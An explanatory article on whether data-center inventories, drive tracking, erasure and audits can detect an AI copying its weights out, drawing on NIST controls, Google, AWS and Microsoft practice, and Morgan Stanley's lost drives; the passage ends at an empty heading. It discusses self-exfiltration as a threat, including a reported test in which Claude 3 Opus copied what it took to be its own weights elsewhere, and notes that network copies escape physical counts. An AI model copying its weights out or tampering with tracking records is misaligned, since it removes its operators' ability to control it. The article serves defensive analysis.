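# Physical tracking of servers, drives and model weights as a defense against AI self-exfiltration

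## What a data center's inventory records, and what it means for an AI to leave

A data center is a building or group of buildings that houses servers, the drives that store their data, and the network equipment that connects them. Its operator keeps an asset inventory, which lists the serial number, location and status of each server, chip and drive. Operators keep these records because the equipment is expensive, auditors ask where it went, and a discarded drive that still holds customer data can lead to a data breach. More recently, AI safety researchers have raised the possibility that an advanced AI system could arrange to be moved somewhere its operator does not control. Inventories were not designed to detect this, and how much they would reveal depends on what has to physically move.

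### Model weights as files

For an AI model to leave a data center, its weights, the numbers it learns in training, would have to leave. Sella Nevo and colleagues (2024) at RAND, a US policy research organization, describe weights as the parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Operators store weights as files, which servers load into the memory of specialized chips to run the model. Servers can run the model from any copy of the files, and making a copy leaves the original unchanged.

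The size of a model's weight files is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. A model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each needs 2 terabytes. Developers often store weights at one byte each, with some loss of precision, which halves the total to 1 terabyte. Shops sell portable drives of that size, and the larger drives in data centers hold tens of terabytes, so the whole model fits on one drive.

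Nevo and colleagues counted size as an advantage for the defender, because an operator can more easily monitor or prevent the copying of a very large file. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, written by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, makes the same argument, noting that an engineer can memorize an algorithm or explain it to someone over dinner, but nobody can memorize a terabyte of data. The advantage is greatest for data that crosses a network, where monitoring software is more likely to detect a large transfer. It is much weaker for a drive carried in a coat pocket, because a drive holding 2 terabytes looks the same as an empty one.

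Anyone who obtains the weights avoids the cost of producing them, which RAND put at a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Using the weights requires the model's architecture, which an expert may be able to infer from them, and enough computing power to run the model. An AI that had left its operator would also need suitable hardware, because weights stored on a drive do nothing until they are loaded and run.

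### What it means for an AI to leave

Self-exfiltration happens when an AI system copies or moves its own weights to a place its operator does not control, or gets someone else to do so. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, gave an early statement of the idea under that name in his essay *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability* (2023). He noted that several projects had begun to measure risky abilities in language models, such as replicating autonomously, persuading people and exploiting security holes, and singled out self-exfiltration as a key one. Unlike an outside thief, who first has to get into the network, the model already runs there.

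*Linkpost for Jan Leike on Self-Exfiltration* quotes Leike's rule of thumb that a company controls a model if the model runs on the company's own servers. Once the model runs on someone else's servers, the company can write to the administrators, but they may not answer or cooperate. Leike thought exfiltration would probably be impossible to reverse, because copies and backups are easy to make and hard to track down. Fortune (2026) described a test in which Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus copied what it believed were its own weights to a separate server.

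An AI can also do damage far away without its weights moving. An AI agent is a model plus software that lets it act, and that software can send commands to distant machines while the model keeps running on its original servers. A report that an agent has broken out of its test environment is therefore not evidence that any weights have moved. In *But have the weights left the server*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant said they knew of no disclosure or suggestion that anyone, including OpenAI's own models, had breached OpenAI's weights.

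Weights can leave by three routes:

| Route | What leaves | Which object changes location |
|---|---|---|
| Network copy | Weights, as data over a network | None |
| Carried copy | Weights, on a drive or other medium that a person or vehicle takes out | The drive or other medium |
| Moved hardware | Servers or chips that someone ships, diverts or reassigns to another place or holder | The servers or chips, unless only the holder changes |

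Copying data over a network leaves every drive in place. Two terabytes cross a link of 10 gigabits per second in about 27 minutes, or far longer under an egress limit (a cap on how much data can leave a protected network in a given time). Carrying a copy out does move an object, but it may be one the operator never registered, such as a drive someone brought from home. Moving registered hardware affects the inventory most directly, because equipment with known serial numbers disappears from its recorded place. Reassignment is harder to detect, because if a server passes to another customer but stays in its rack, its recorded location remains correct and only the entry for its holder goes out of date.

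An AI system cannot pick up a drive, so people, or machines acting for them, have to carry any copies and move any hardware. In a data center, they normally do this under work orders and tickets.

### How an operator tracks a drive

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out the usual controls in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalog for federal agencies that private companies can also adopt. Security staff mostly call it SP 800-53 and refer to each control by a short code. Many controls have blanks for the organization to fill in, including how often to count equipment, so two operators can both follow the catalog and still have quite different practices.

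A data center begins recording a drive when it is delivered. Under PE-16, the control for delivery and removal, the operator authorizes and records all equipment entering or leaving the building. Staff check the delivery against the order and add each item to the inventory that CM-8, the control for component inventories, requires. NIST's list of useful entries includes the date of receipt, cost, model, serial number, manufacturer, supplier and physical location. Each item also needs a unique identifier so that nobody counts it twice, and staff usually attach a tag showing that identifier.

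When the drive is installed, its recorded location changes from a storeroom shelf to a specific slot in a rack. After that, it should move only under a ticket, a work order that names the item, the destination, the reason and the person who approved the move. CM-3, which governs changes to a system, likewise calls for someone to review and approve each change beforehand and for someone to document it. One of NIST's optional additions to CM-8 makes updating the inventory part of every installation and removal, on the grounds that staff are more likely to miss the information if they leave it for later. Another assigns a responsible person to each component.

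Even so, the inventory does not always match what is in the room. A technician may replace a failed drive and type the wrong serial number into the ticket, for example. Operators therefore count the equipment from time to time and reconcile the count with the inventory, explaining every difference. *Automation Support for Security Assessments*, a NIST report by Dempsey and Moore on automating such checks for hardware, calls the two sides of this comparison the "desired state" and the "actual state". An entry without a device suggests a loss or a clerical error, while a device without an entry suggests that equipment came in outside the normal process. Most differences probably have mundane explanations, but an operator who assumes every mismatch is a typing error will miss a theft.

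To decommission a drive that has failed or grown too old, a technician removes it, updates the inventory and puts it into locked storage, where staff sign items in and out. If the drive goes to another site, MP-5, the control for media transport, restricts the work to authorized people and requires records of the journey. NIST mentions locked containers and encryption as ways to protect the drive in transit. An optional addition requires an identified custodian, who can transfer responsibility only to another identified custodian. The resulting record of who held the drive, where and when, is the chain of custody.

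MP-6, the control for media sanitization, applies before the drive goes to a new user, a buyer or a scrapyard. The operator must make its data unrecoverable, and a certificate then closes the drive's record. For sensitive material, NIST offers a version that requires two qualified people to sanitize the drive together, partly to guard against false claims that it was done. Google, among others, follows this kind of process from a drive's purchase to its destruction.

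### What barcodes, radio tags and network queries observe

A barcode scan records that someone scanned a particular label at a particular time. It doesn't verify that the label is on the right device, and the operator learns nothing new until the next scan.

Radio tags remove some of the dependence on staff. A tag responds when it is within range of a reader, so a reader at a doorway can register a tagged server passing through without anyone aiming a scanner at it. Here too, the system detects the tag and infers that the device is with it. Metal enclosures can block the signal, and a drive inside a server may have no tag of its own. Such tracking falls under NIST's PE-20 control, asset monitoring and tracking, under which the operator tracks the location and movement of chosen assets within controlled areas. NIST says the purpose is to keep critical equipment in authorized locations, and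 it does not prescribe a technology.

Automatic discovery software sends queries over the network and lists the devices that respond, often with serial numbers that the devices themselves report. It can run every hour and find machines that nobody entered in the inventory. An optional part of CM-8 has the operator search automatically for unauthorized components and then cut them off from the network, isolate them or alert someone. A reply shows that a device is connected, but this is weaker evidence than seeing the device in its rack. Equipment that is switched off or on a shelf does not reply. NIST points out that virtual machines (computers simulated in software) are invisible to the network when idle, and that some simple devices cannot run the programs that detection may depend on.

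The methods are more useful together. If the last barcode scan put a server in rack 12 and the server has since stopped answering queries, it may have failed, lost its connection or been removed from the building, and someone can go to the rack and look. But none of these checks involves reading the files on a drive, so an operator can know which slot every device is in and still not know which devices hold a copy of the weights.

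### Clearing, purging and destroying drives

The current guide to erasure is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* by Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), which NIST published in final form on September 26, 2025, as Revision 2 of SP 800-88. It replaced a 2014 version and gives less detail on technique. According to NIST's release notice, it still gives its own guidance on erasing data by destroying the encryption keys, but otherwise refers readers to the engineering standard IEEE 2883, National Security Agency specifications or a standard their organization has approved.

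In the public draft of July 2025, Chandramouli and Hibbard define three levels of sanitization by how hard it would be to recover the data. Clearing a drive means overwriting or resetting all the storage a user can reach, which prevents simple recovery through the ordinary interface. Purging makes recovery infeasible even with the best laboratory techniques, but may leave the drive reusable. Destruction makes recovery equally infeasible and leaves the drive unable to store data.

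The difference between clearing and purging can matter for large files. Many drives have more storage than users can access, as a reserve against wear. In the draft's example, a drive has 1,024 gigabytes of physical capacity, but the user can reach only 900. User data may be anywhere in the full 1,024, so overwriting the visible part can miss some of it.

Cryptographic erase, a form of purging, avoids the problem on drives that encrypt everything they store. The operator destroys the encryption key, typically in a fraction of a second, which makes all the data on the drive unreadable, even terabytes of weights. This works only if the drive encrypted the data from the start and no copy of the key survives in a backup or with a third party.

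After sanitization, someone fills in a certificate for each drive. A full certificate records the drive's manufacturer, model and serial number, the method and tool used, how staff verified the result, the drive's destination if known, and the name and signature of the person who checked the work. The person doing the erasure may simply scan each drive's barcodes into a tracking application.

Chandramouli and Hibbard are clear that a certificate proves little by itself. If tracking has broken down earlier in the drives' lives, the sanitization records show that particular drives went through the process, but not whether the operator is sanitizing everything it ever brought into use. An operator with 1,000 certificates can prove 1,000 erasures, but has to check the records of receipt and removal to find out whether there should have been 1,001.

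### Counting objects and counting copies

Suppose a hall contains 10,000 drives and one of them holds a model's weights. Somebody, or the model itself, copies the weights over the network to a machine in another country. The next count shows all 10,000 drives in their slots with the right serial numbers. The inventory is still accurate, but it has no field for the number of copies of the weights, which has risen from one to two.

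Past leaks illustrate this basic limit of physical tracking. By 2024, RAND had counted one irreversible leak of a model that was then among the best available, and a second leak that arguably qualified. The sources it cites concern models from Meta and the French company Mistral, whose weights spread as files. A count of drives at either company would presumably have found none missing.

One control in SP 800-53, CM-12 (information location), comes closer to counting copies. Under this control, an organization documents where chosen information is stored, on which components, who has access to it, and any change in its location. An AI company could use it to keep a register of every authorized copy of its weights, including backups. If a drive went missing, the company would know at once whether it was supposed to hold weights. But the register would list only the copies that someone had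 entered. To find an unrecorded copy, the company would have to search the contents of drives or monitor the traffic between them, and searching its own equipment would not find a copy on a stranger's machine.

### Prevention, detection and reconstruction

A control can prevent a move, detect it, or help investigators work out afterwards what happened. A guard who refuses to release a server without an authorization prevents a move. So does MP-7, the control on media use, under which an operator can disable the ports that accept portable drives and must ban portable drives with no identifiable owner. Security checks at the exit, an optional NIST addition for catching information or components on their way out, detect a move in progress and may also stop it. Custody records and door logs mostly help investigators afterwards. Cameras often do too, because NIST's optional addition on video surveillance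 has the operator keep the recordings and review them at intervals it chooses, but does not require anyone to watch the footage live.

The role an inventory count can play in a defense depends on how often it is done. If a data center does a full count every 90 days, a drive that disappears at a random time goes unnoticed for 45 days on average and 90 at most, unless something else reveals the loss sooner.

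The harm from such a delay depends on how the weights leave. If someone steals a server, an investigator who hears of it six weeks late can still follow the shipping records, and recovering the machine solves the problem if nobody has copied its drives. If the weights were copied out, six weeks is plenty of time to duplicate them many times, and recovering the first copy achieves little if Leike is right about how hard it is to find every copy. Late discovery can still show how the weights got out and who or what was involved, but keeping them in requires prevention, or detection fast enough to interrupt the transfer or stop the drive from leaving the building.

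## How Google tracks its drives from purchase to destruction

Google has published more than most companies about how it tracks drives, so it is a useful example of controls like NIST's working across millions of devices. Google uses barcodes and asset tags linked to a central database to track all its storage equipment through purchase, installation, retirement and destruction. Nearly all the public detail comes from Google's own staff and documents, some of it several years old, so it describes how Google intends the process to work.

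### From the loading dock to the rack

New drives arrive by truck at the data center's loading dock. According to *One percent of Googlers get to visit a data center* (Wong, 2020), Google protects each site with six layers of physical security, and the dock is in the third. Trucks need approval to reach it, and a guard must be present whenever a shipment arrives or leaves. The dock is physically isolated from the rest of the data center, so delivery drivers cannot get to the servers.

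Staff scan the drive's tag when they install it and at later stages until they retire it. Anyone going further into the building must scan a badge at every access point. Some security layers also have a circle lock, a tubular doorway that admits one person at a time after checking their badge and scanning their eyes.

Google uses metal detectors, cameras, biometric checks, vehicle barriers and laser-based intrusion detection to stop equipment leaving the floor without authorization. The inventory covers only drives that Google has tagged, but metal detectors can also react to a drive that someone brought from home. Small objects are harder to detect. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte and contains very little metal.

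Google also guards against insiders who are allowed on the data center floor. It removes or disables exposed ports on its machines, locks down the rest in firmware (the low-level software built into hardware) and monitors storage media for tampering. Some racks have locked enclosures with alarms. If a rack door alarm goes off and a machine's case opens, Google may treat this as a high-risk event. Programs on the exposed machines can then shut down sensitive services and wipe sensitive data, and the network can cut off the rack. Google can therefore detect tampering with a drive in a running server before the next count.

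### Failure, erasure and destruction

A drive that fails a performance test goes to an area called Disk Erase, in the sixth and innermost layer. Google also retires working drives when it upgrades to larger or more efficient ones. For nearly two decades, it erased both kinds by overwriting them with zeros. It then read the entire disk to confirm that no customer data remained, as Google's *Once is never enough* (2018) describes. By 2024, Google required two independent verifications before an encrypted drive could leave its custody. If a drive did not pass, Google shredded it on site.

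If a drive is too broken to overwrite, staff keep it in secure storage until they can destroy it. One of Google's machines pushes a steel piston through the center of the drive, which bends the platters that hold the data. A shredder then cuts the drive into small pieces for recycling.

The wait in storage is probably the weakest point in the sequence. The drive may still hold data, and because it is no longer in a server, no machine will report its removal. Until someone destroys it, Google depends on the lock, the cameras and the accuracy of its records.

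### Fewer handlers, more software

Google has automated much of the work in Disk Erase. Joe Kava, then its vice president for data centers, told the trade publication Data Center Knowledge that the company used industrial robots like those in car factories. The robots were most useful during large upgrades, such as replacing every two-terabyte drive with a ten-terabyte one, when thousands of drives come out at once.

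Kava said that automation also made the chain of custody shorter and easier to manage, because fewer people touched each drive. Each time a drive changes hands, somebody could take it, mislay it or record it wrongly. But the robots lacked the dexterity to pull out a server and disconnect its cables, so people still did that part and handled each drive for at least some of the way from the rack to the eraser.

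In November 2025 Google began moving from overwriting its drives to cryptographic erasure, which destroys only the encryption keys (Pescitelli 2025, *The future of media sanitization at Google*). Modern drives had become too large and complex for overwriting to be practical. Under the old process, Google also had to destroy a significant number of devices every year because they failed verification, and many such devices can now be reused.

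The change makes Google more dependent on software. Anyone can see that a drive has been shredded, but a drive looks the same whether or not its key has been deleted, so the evidence of deletion is a record in the key-management system. According to Pescitelli, Google has independent mechanisms verify that the keys are permanently gone. This is a sensible precaution, although those mechanisms presumably consist largely of software too.

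Replacing people with software probably improves security against an ordinary thief, since fewer people can steal drives or mistype serial numbers. But if the suspect is an AI system, the records are useful evidence only if that system cannot alter them. An operator would therefore have to keep it out of the asset database, the key-management system and the software that directs the robots. Google's technicians may not provide an independent check either, because when Kava gave the interview they already worked partly from automated scripts that diagnosed server faults.

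### Millions of authorized exits

Google reuses and sells much of its old equipment, which makes tracking harder than if equipment left only as scrap. *Circular Economy at Work in Google Data Centers* (Rana and Brandt, 2016) describes how the company sends decommissioned servers to a central hub, where staff take them apart and inspect the components. Usable parts go back into inventory, which does not distinguish refurbished parts from new ones, so a drive may serve in several machines before it leaves Google. The components Google sold were mainly hard drives, memory modules and networking equipment.

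In 2024 Google recovered about 8.8 million components for reuse or resale, including more than 3 million hard drives, or more than 8,000 drives a day. Gassmann and Ellis say in *What we've learned in 10 years of data center circularity* that the company securely wiped the drives first. If the records were wrong for one drive in 100,000, Google would still have about 30 drives a year to explain.

Google's *Innovating across our operations and supply chain* counts more than 7.5 million components for 2025, but this includes only parts recovered for internal reuse, so it does not show a fall from the year before. *What Google's latest report means for ITAD* (Daoud, 2026), an article for the trade that resells and recycles old computer equipment, reports that Google sold another 2.6 million components that year and more than 54 million since 2015. Sales over that period averaged roughly five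 million a year, about twice the 2025 figure.

Drives that Google sells are allowed to leave intact, so a guard who sees a pallet of drives on the dock cannot tell by looking whether they belong there. The guard has to rely on paperwork that matches the serial numbers to completed erasures. Daoud would like future reports to explain how Google tracks components after they leave its custody. This tracking hardly matters for a properly erased drive, but if an erasure had failed, Google would need to know who bought the drive.

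### Amazon and Microsoft

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), runs a similar system. AWS's *Data Center Controls* describes an inventory that records each asset's owner, location, status and maintenance. Storage devices that have held customer data stay under AWS's control until it has securely decommissioned them. Retired racks then go to what the company calls reverse logistics hubs, where workers take them apart after Amazon has sanitized all media that store data.

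Like Google, Amazon sells used equipment. Amazon (2024) reported that it had recycled or sold 23.5 million components since 2023, but gave no separate figure for drives. It also tries to keep working drives in service longer, which has avoided the need for more than one million new drives since 2023, according to Amazon's *Sustainability Report 2025 AWS Summary*. AWS's rule concerns the state of the data and doesn't specify whether a sanitized drive may be sold intact.

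Microsoft's policy is stricter. It reused more than 3.2 million components in 2024, but according to its *Circularity in Action* (2025), it shreds parts from data-bearing devices at its data center campuses and recycling centers. Microsoft's *Secure and Sustainable Disposal of Hard Disks* reports that two million hard drives were shredded in 2022. There is at least one exception to the policy. Microsoft may securely erase a failed drive and return it to its manufacturer for repair or replacement.

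At Microsoft, two data center staff supervise any intact drive that leaves the secured area, and authorized people stay with it until it is destroyed. Microsoft ships media in locked containers with tamper-proof seals, and the recipient checks the contents against the inventory.

A shredding rule is wasteful but easy to enforce, because a guard has reason to stop nearly every intact drive at an exit. At Google an intact drive may be legitimate, so the guard's decision depends on the accuracy of the erasure record. Microsoft may also come to shred less, because some of its employees have built a robot that takes drives apart and destroys only the platters, so that the company can recover the rare metals in the other parts.

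### What outside auditors test

Cloud companies usually point to two kinds of audit as evidence that they follow their own rules. One is SOC 2, a report that accounting firms write under standards set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Microsoft explains that in the more demanding version, Type 2, the auditor judges whether the company describes its controls fairly, and whether those controls are suitably designed and operated effectively over a stated period. One of the security criteria is that a company should keep protecting a piece of equipment until nobody can recover the data on it.

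ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certification body checks that a company has assessed its risks, chosen controls for them and put those controls into operation. The standard's list of controls includes an inventory of assets, the handling of storage media and the secure disposal of equipment, but a company can leave out a control if it justifies the omission. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year in between.

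AWS says outside auditors examine it against more than 2,600 requirements during a year. AWS's *Data Layer* says that, depending on the certification, auditors may watch security camera feeds and interview employees about how they dispose of media. The auditors may also test media disposal directly.

Auditors normally check a sample of events rather than every drive, which works well for finding a sloppy process but poorly for finding one stolen drive. They might pick 25 retirements from the past year and ask for the ticket and erasure record behind each one. The sample size is largely a matter of professional judgment. If 5% of retirements had no proper record, a random sample of 25 would include at least one of them about 72% of the time. If a single drive had gone missing out of 100,000, the chance of picking it would be one in 4,000, and only if the auditor sampled from the purchase records,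 since a drive that vanished before erasure has no erasure certificate.

The audit firm Deloitte examined Microsoft's Azure cloud for the year to September 2024 and concluded, in Microsoft's *System and Organization Controls (SOC) 2 Report*, that the controls had operated effectively in all material respects, despite three exceptions in its tests. Deloitte offered reasonable assurance, not certainty, and warned that people can make mistakes or get around controls. It also drew attention to a cyberattack in which the state-sponsored group Midnight Blizzard stole passwords and other secrets and used them to reach some of Microsoft's source code repositories. So a company can lose files over a network and still receive a clean audit opinion for the same system.

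Full SOC 2 reports go to customers, regulators and other parties with a direct interest. The public usually sees at most a short version called a SOC 3 report. Microsoft's *System and Organization Controls (SOC) 3* explains that in this version, management asserts that its controls work and the auditor gives an opinion on that assertion. Outsiders can learn that an auditor found the controls generally effective, but not whether any drives are missing. The companies' reuse figures are self-reported.

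### Storage arrays and rented space

Google designs most of its own servers, and many organizations could not easily copy its approach. In January 2026, members of a cryptography mailing list discussed a proposal to label every disk on the outside, record its whole history and let it leave only after being destroyed. Moffat (2026), in *Magnetic media destruction question*, liked the idea and thought it could work for Google and similar cloud providers. But in a traditional company data center, staff would usually have to pull drives out of servers and storage arrays to label them, which would take a lot of discipline and could sometimes affect the equipment's support arrangements.

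A storage array is a cabinet of drives that other computers use as if it were one large disk. If the owner's inventory lists the array as a single item, a drive could disappear from inside without changing the count. But many arrays can report the serial numbers of their drives, so the owner can compare those reports over time without opening the cabinet. Backup tapes are often easier to track because, as Moffat pointed out, tape libraries commonly use barcodes already.

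Many AI developers rent their computing power and have no drives to count. Amazon names Anthropic and OpenAI among the customers running AI workloads on its infrastructure. A cloud customer sees storage space, not individual devices, and Google spreads each customer's data across machines shared by many customers. If a drive disappeared, the developer would normally learn of it only if the cloud provider noticed, worked out whose data was on it and told the developer. A developer that keeps model weights in a rented cloud should probably have a contract that requires the provider to do all three.

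A developer that puts its own servers in someone else's building can count them, but the landlord controls who enters. When Google places servers in third-party data centers, it operates its own cameras, metal detectors and biometric systems in addition to the landlord's. A smaller tenant could do the same around its own racks, at some expense.

### A missing drive and a copied file

If someone pulled a drive holding part of a model's weights out of a Google server and tried to walk out with it, the machine might report the tampering, and the metal detector at the exit might go off. Even if both failed, the database would still list a drive that nobody could find. The stolen drive would probably hold only unreadable fragments, because Google encrypts user data before writing it to storage and spreads it over many machines.

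Copying the weights as a file would set off none of this, because storage systems copy data constantly. Google keeps several copies of customers' data, sometimes in different parts of the world, and automatically moves data between facilities when hardware or network conditions change. Deleted data can survive in backups for up to about six months. Nobody scans a tag when data is copied or moved this way, and nobody would if a model's weights were sent to a machine outside Google.

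## Morgan Stanley's missing drives and servers

In 2016 the US bank Morgan Stanley closed two data centers, and hard drives containing unencrypted customer data ended up for sale on the internet. Regulators spent years on the case and published far more detail than companies usually give about their own mistakes. The fullest account is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2022) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US brokers and investment advisers. Its findings are part of a settlement in which Morgan Stanley's brokerage subsidiary neither admitted nor denied them.

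The drives left under a signed contract and with the bank's permission, so a guard at the exit would have had no reason to stop them. Once they were on the truck, the bank could only find out what happened to them by checking the contractor's work.

### A moving company hired to destroy data

The data centers were in Poughkeepsie, New York, and Columbus, Ohio. Morgan Stanley hired a moving company to take out the equipment and get rid of any data on it. The company had no experience in data destruction, and the bank knew it was strictly a moving company. In a 2013 risk assessment, bank staff had listed trucking, storage and long-distance moving among the company's services.

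A recycling firm, the only company in the plan that knew how to erase drives, was supposed to do the wiping. It had bid for the job with a moving company, and the 2014 contract named the recycling firm. But the bank never vetted it. The bank formally approved only the moving company, on the basis that the mover would not use a subcontractor.

Customers who later sued the bank alleged that it had ended a contract with IBM, its longstanding supplier for this work, to save about $100,000. E-Scrap News, a trade publication for electronics recyclers, reported the claim in 2021. Morgan Stanley disputed the plaintiffs' allegations.

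The plan was reasonable. The bank was to receive a list of the devices collected, a report on what happened to each one, certificates of destruction, and 60 to 70% of the money from any resale.

The moving company handled about 4,900 devices. Many of them stored no data, but they included 53 storage arrays containing roughly 1,000 hard drives. The company also removed about 8,000 backup tapes from one of the data centers.

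### From the data center to an online auction

At first the work went roughly as planned. The moving company delivered equipment to the recycling firm, which entered each device in a database and then either destroyed it or wiped and sold it. But early in the project, the moving company stopped using the recycling firm and began selling the bank's equipment to a reseller without telling the bank.

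The moving company invited the reseller to bid for the drives in what it called an auction, but there were no other bidders. The reseller had the equipment to destroy data, but the moving company never asked it to, and the reseller understood that someone had already wiped the drives. The reseller then sold them to other buyers.

The SEC did not name the companies, but Morgan Stanley's lawyers did in an August 2021 court filing, which Resource Recycling (2021) described. They identified the moving company as Triple Crown and the reseller as AnythingIT, and said AnythingIT had sold the devices to a third company, KruseCom, which destroyed some and sold others online. They accused Triple Crown of breaking its contract and billing fraudulently. They also accused AnythingIT of failing to wipe the devices, but AnythingIT replied that it had bought used equipment and that nobody had hired it to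 wipe anything. The SEC's later findings support AnythingIT on that point.

The bank also lost the partial protection its storage arrays could have provided. These arrays split each piece of data across several drives, so a reader needs most of an array's drives, in the right order. The bank's own rules therefore advised against transporting several drives from one array together unless the transport was secure. But the moving company took the arrays away with the drives still in their shelves, and the reseller sold shelves with the drives still in them, so a buyer could get a complete set in one purchase.

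### Paperwork in place of verification

Morgan Stanley had access to records of much of this work, but nearly all of them came from the companies it was paying or from companies they dealt with.

| Record | Who wrote it | What the bank did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Database of devices collected, wiped and resold | The recycling firm | Had direct access, but nobody monitored it |
| Certificates of destruction | The recycling firm | Received them through the moving company, and did not act when they stopped |
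| Certificates of indemnification | The reseller | Did not review them |
| Invoices for collection, shipping and wiping | The moving company | Paid them |
| Risk assessments of the moving company | The bank | Lowered the remaining risk from "Moderate" to "Low" in May 2017 |
| Email about the backup tapes | The reseller | Relied on it as the only evidence of destruction |

The certificates of indemnification are the clearest example of paperwork replacing verification. In them, the reseller stated only that it had taken possession of the devices and accepted the risk of losing them. The moving company forwarded them to the bank as certificates of destruction. Anyone at the bank who opened one would have seen the logo of the reseller, a company unfamiliar to the bank, and no evidence that the devices had been wiped.

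The invoices were also poor evidence that the drives had been wiped, because the moving company kept charging for wiping after it had stopped using the recycling firm, and the bank kept paying. The bank apparently never asked for its share of the resale money. If it had, someone would probably have had to list what had been sold and to whom.

Reading the certificates would have exposed this failure, but it would not have verified that the drives were blank. A more careful contractor could have sent a convincing certificate for a drive it had never touched. The bank would have had to examine some of the drives to check that they were blank.

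The bank needed to record each drive's serial number as the drive left and then match that number to proof of erasure. An ordinary inventory count would not have helped much, because an empty slot suggests a missing drive in a working data center, but every slot ends up empty in one that is closing. According to the plaintiffs, the bank had used inventory software to track the retired devices early in the project and then stopped.

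After the recycling firm dropped out, nobody was wiping anything, so a cheap spot check of a handful of the drives supposedly ready for sale would very likely have revealed the problem.

The bank already had a rule like this for backup tapes. A contractor had to destroy tapes within 24 hours, the bank had to inspect a random sample, and the certificate had to specify the method of destruction. The moving company handled 40,000 tapes in 2015 and 2016, and none of them went through the required process. The recycling firm did shred 32,000 of them. For the other 8,000, the bank has only a January 2018 email from the reseller, who said they had gone to an incinerator in June 2016. The reseller added that the lot number the bank had given did not match its own.

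### A mismatch over serial numbers

The bank did compare serial numbers on one job. In early 2017 the moving company removed 61 servers from a site in Weehawken, New Jersey, and supplied a certificate for the servers. The bank's standard required a certificate identifying each of the 244 hard drives inside them, so the bank asked for a new one. The serial numbers on the new certificate did not match the bank's records.

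The records differed because each drive carried more than one serial number, and the bank and the moving company had written down different ones. The drives no longer existed, so nobody could check their labels. The bank had to get information from the manufacturers before it could confirm that the numbers on the certificate belonged to its drives.

A reconciliation before the drives were shredded would have settled the matter far more easily. Both sides should also agree on which number to record. Otherwise, an operator can spend weeks investigating a theft that never happened, or get so used to false alarms that it dismisses a real one.

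The SEC found that the bank knew of problems with the moving company's record-keeping by March 2017. The bank did not look into the company's earlier jobs, and two months later its staff lowered the risk rating. By then, the data center drives had been out of the bank's possession for at least several months.

### From loss to discovery

Morgan Stanley learned of the loss on October 25, 2017, when an IT consultant in Oklahoma emailed to say that he had bought hard drives from an online auction site and could read the bank's data on them. He suggested that the bank should at least be getting "some kind of verification of data destruction" from its vendors. The bank eventually bought the drives back.

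| Date | Event | Time since the work ended in late 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | Consultant emails the bank | Nearly 1 year |
| January 2018 | Bank asks the reseller about the tapes | Just over 1 year |
| July 2020 | Bank notifies about 15 million customers | About 3½ years |
| June 2021 | Bank obtains 14 more drives from a later buyer | About 4½ years |
| September 2022 | SEC issues its order, with most drives still missing | Nearly 6 years |

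The delay of nearly a year is a minimum because it is counted from the end of the project, and some of the equipment left much earlier. The reseller had the tapes by June 2016, 16 months before the consultant wrote, if its email about them is accurate. The first unwiped drives may have left around the same time.

Discovery also depended on luck. The consultant looked at what was on his drives, recognized the data as Morgan Stanley's and told the company. Another buyer might have formatted the drives without looking, or read them and kept quiet. Morgan Stanley has said repeatedly that it found no sign of anyone misusing the data, but it could not examine the drives it had not recovered.

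In 2021 the bank obtained 14 of the roughly 1,000 drives in the storage arrays, which give some idea of what the missing ones might contain. Forensic analysts found at least 140,000 pieces of personal information on 13 of the 14, or nearly 11,000 per drive on average.

Customers were sent notices in July 2020, almost 33 months after the consultant's email. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, directed Morgan Stanley to send the notices about the 2016 incident. In its *Consent Order* (2020), the OCC also found that the bank had failed to keep an appropriate inventory of the customer data on the devices. Without such an inventory, an owner can report that a drive is missing but not whose data it held.

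That gap may help explain why the bank notified so many people. The New Jersey Attorney General's *Security Lapses Affected Personal Information Belonging to More than 755,000 NJ Residents* (2023) gives a much lower figure, reporting that the incidents compromised the information of more than 3.37 million people nationwide. The two numbers may count different things, such as everyone who might have been affected and only those whose data investigators could place on particular devices.

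The OCC fined Morgan Stanley $60 million in October 2020, and the SEC fined it $35 million in September 2022. A settlement with customers included a $60 million fund and required the bank to pay the investigations firm Kroll to search for lost devices for a year. According to E-Scrap News, the plaintiffs' lawyers negotiated the search after learning that someone had recently bought one of the bank's old devices online. The publication put the total cost at more than $163 million, and a $6.5 million settlement with six states in 2023 brought it to nearly $170 million.

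### The missing branch servers

The second failure involved smaller servers in the bank's local branches. These servers kept fragments of recently opened documents so that staff did not have to wait for files from a distant data center. In 2019 Morgan Stanley retired about 500 of them during a hardware refresh.

This time the bank found the problem itself, realizing in February 2020 that four of the servers were missing. Court records described by E-Scrap News indicate that it had been checking its records of the devices it gave to the contractor, Arrow Electronics, as their work together ended. In 2021 the bank extended the search to all the devices its branches had ever used, including those retired before 2019, and could not find another 38, bringing the total to 42.

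A full reconciliation was the right method because the bank had to account for every server to be confident of finding all the gaps. Four servers out of 500 is less than 1%, and an auditor who picked 25 of the 500 at random would have had only about a 19% chance of including any of the four.

The SEC says the bank had not documented what finally happened to the servers, and had neither certificates of destruction nor chain-of-custody records for them. The bank could therefore establish that 42 servers were missing, but not who had last held them or whether someone had destroyed them without recording it. Some of the 38 may have been missing for years.

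The servers had built-in encryption, but the bank did not switch it on until 2018. Because of a flaw in the manufacturer's software, it then protected only new data, and older data remained readable unless it had been overwritten. All 42 missing servers might therefore have held unencrypted customer information.

The six states concluded that adequate vendor controls and hardware inventories could have prevented both incidents. That conclusion is more convincing for the branch servers than for the data centers, where even a perfect list of drives would have helped little unless someone also checked that the drives had been wiped. Their settlement, the Florida Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2023), covers both problems. Morgan Stanley must regularly inventory all hardware that contains customers' personal information, recording each item's name, owner, location and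 serial number where possible, and must write down why if it cannot identify one of these. It must also destroy such equipment on site where possible, and its contracts must forbid disposal companies from reselling hardware that still contains the information.

### What encryption would have changed

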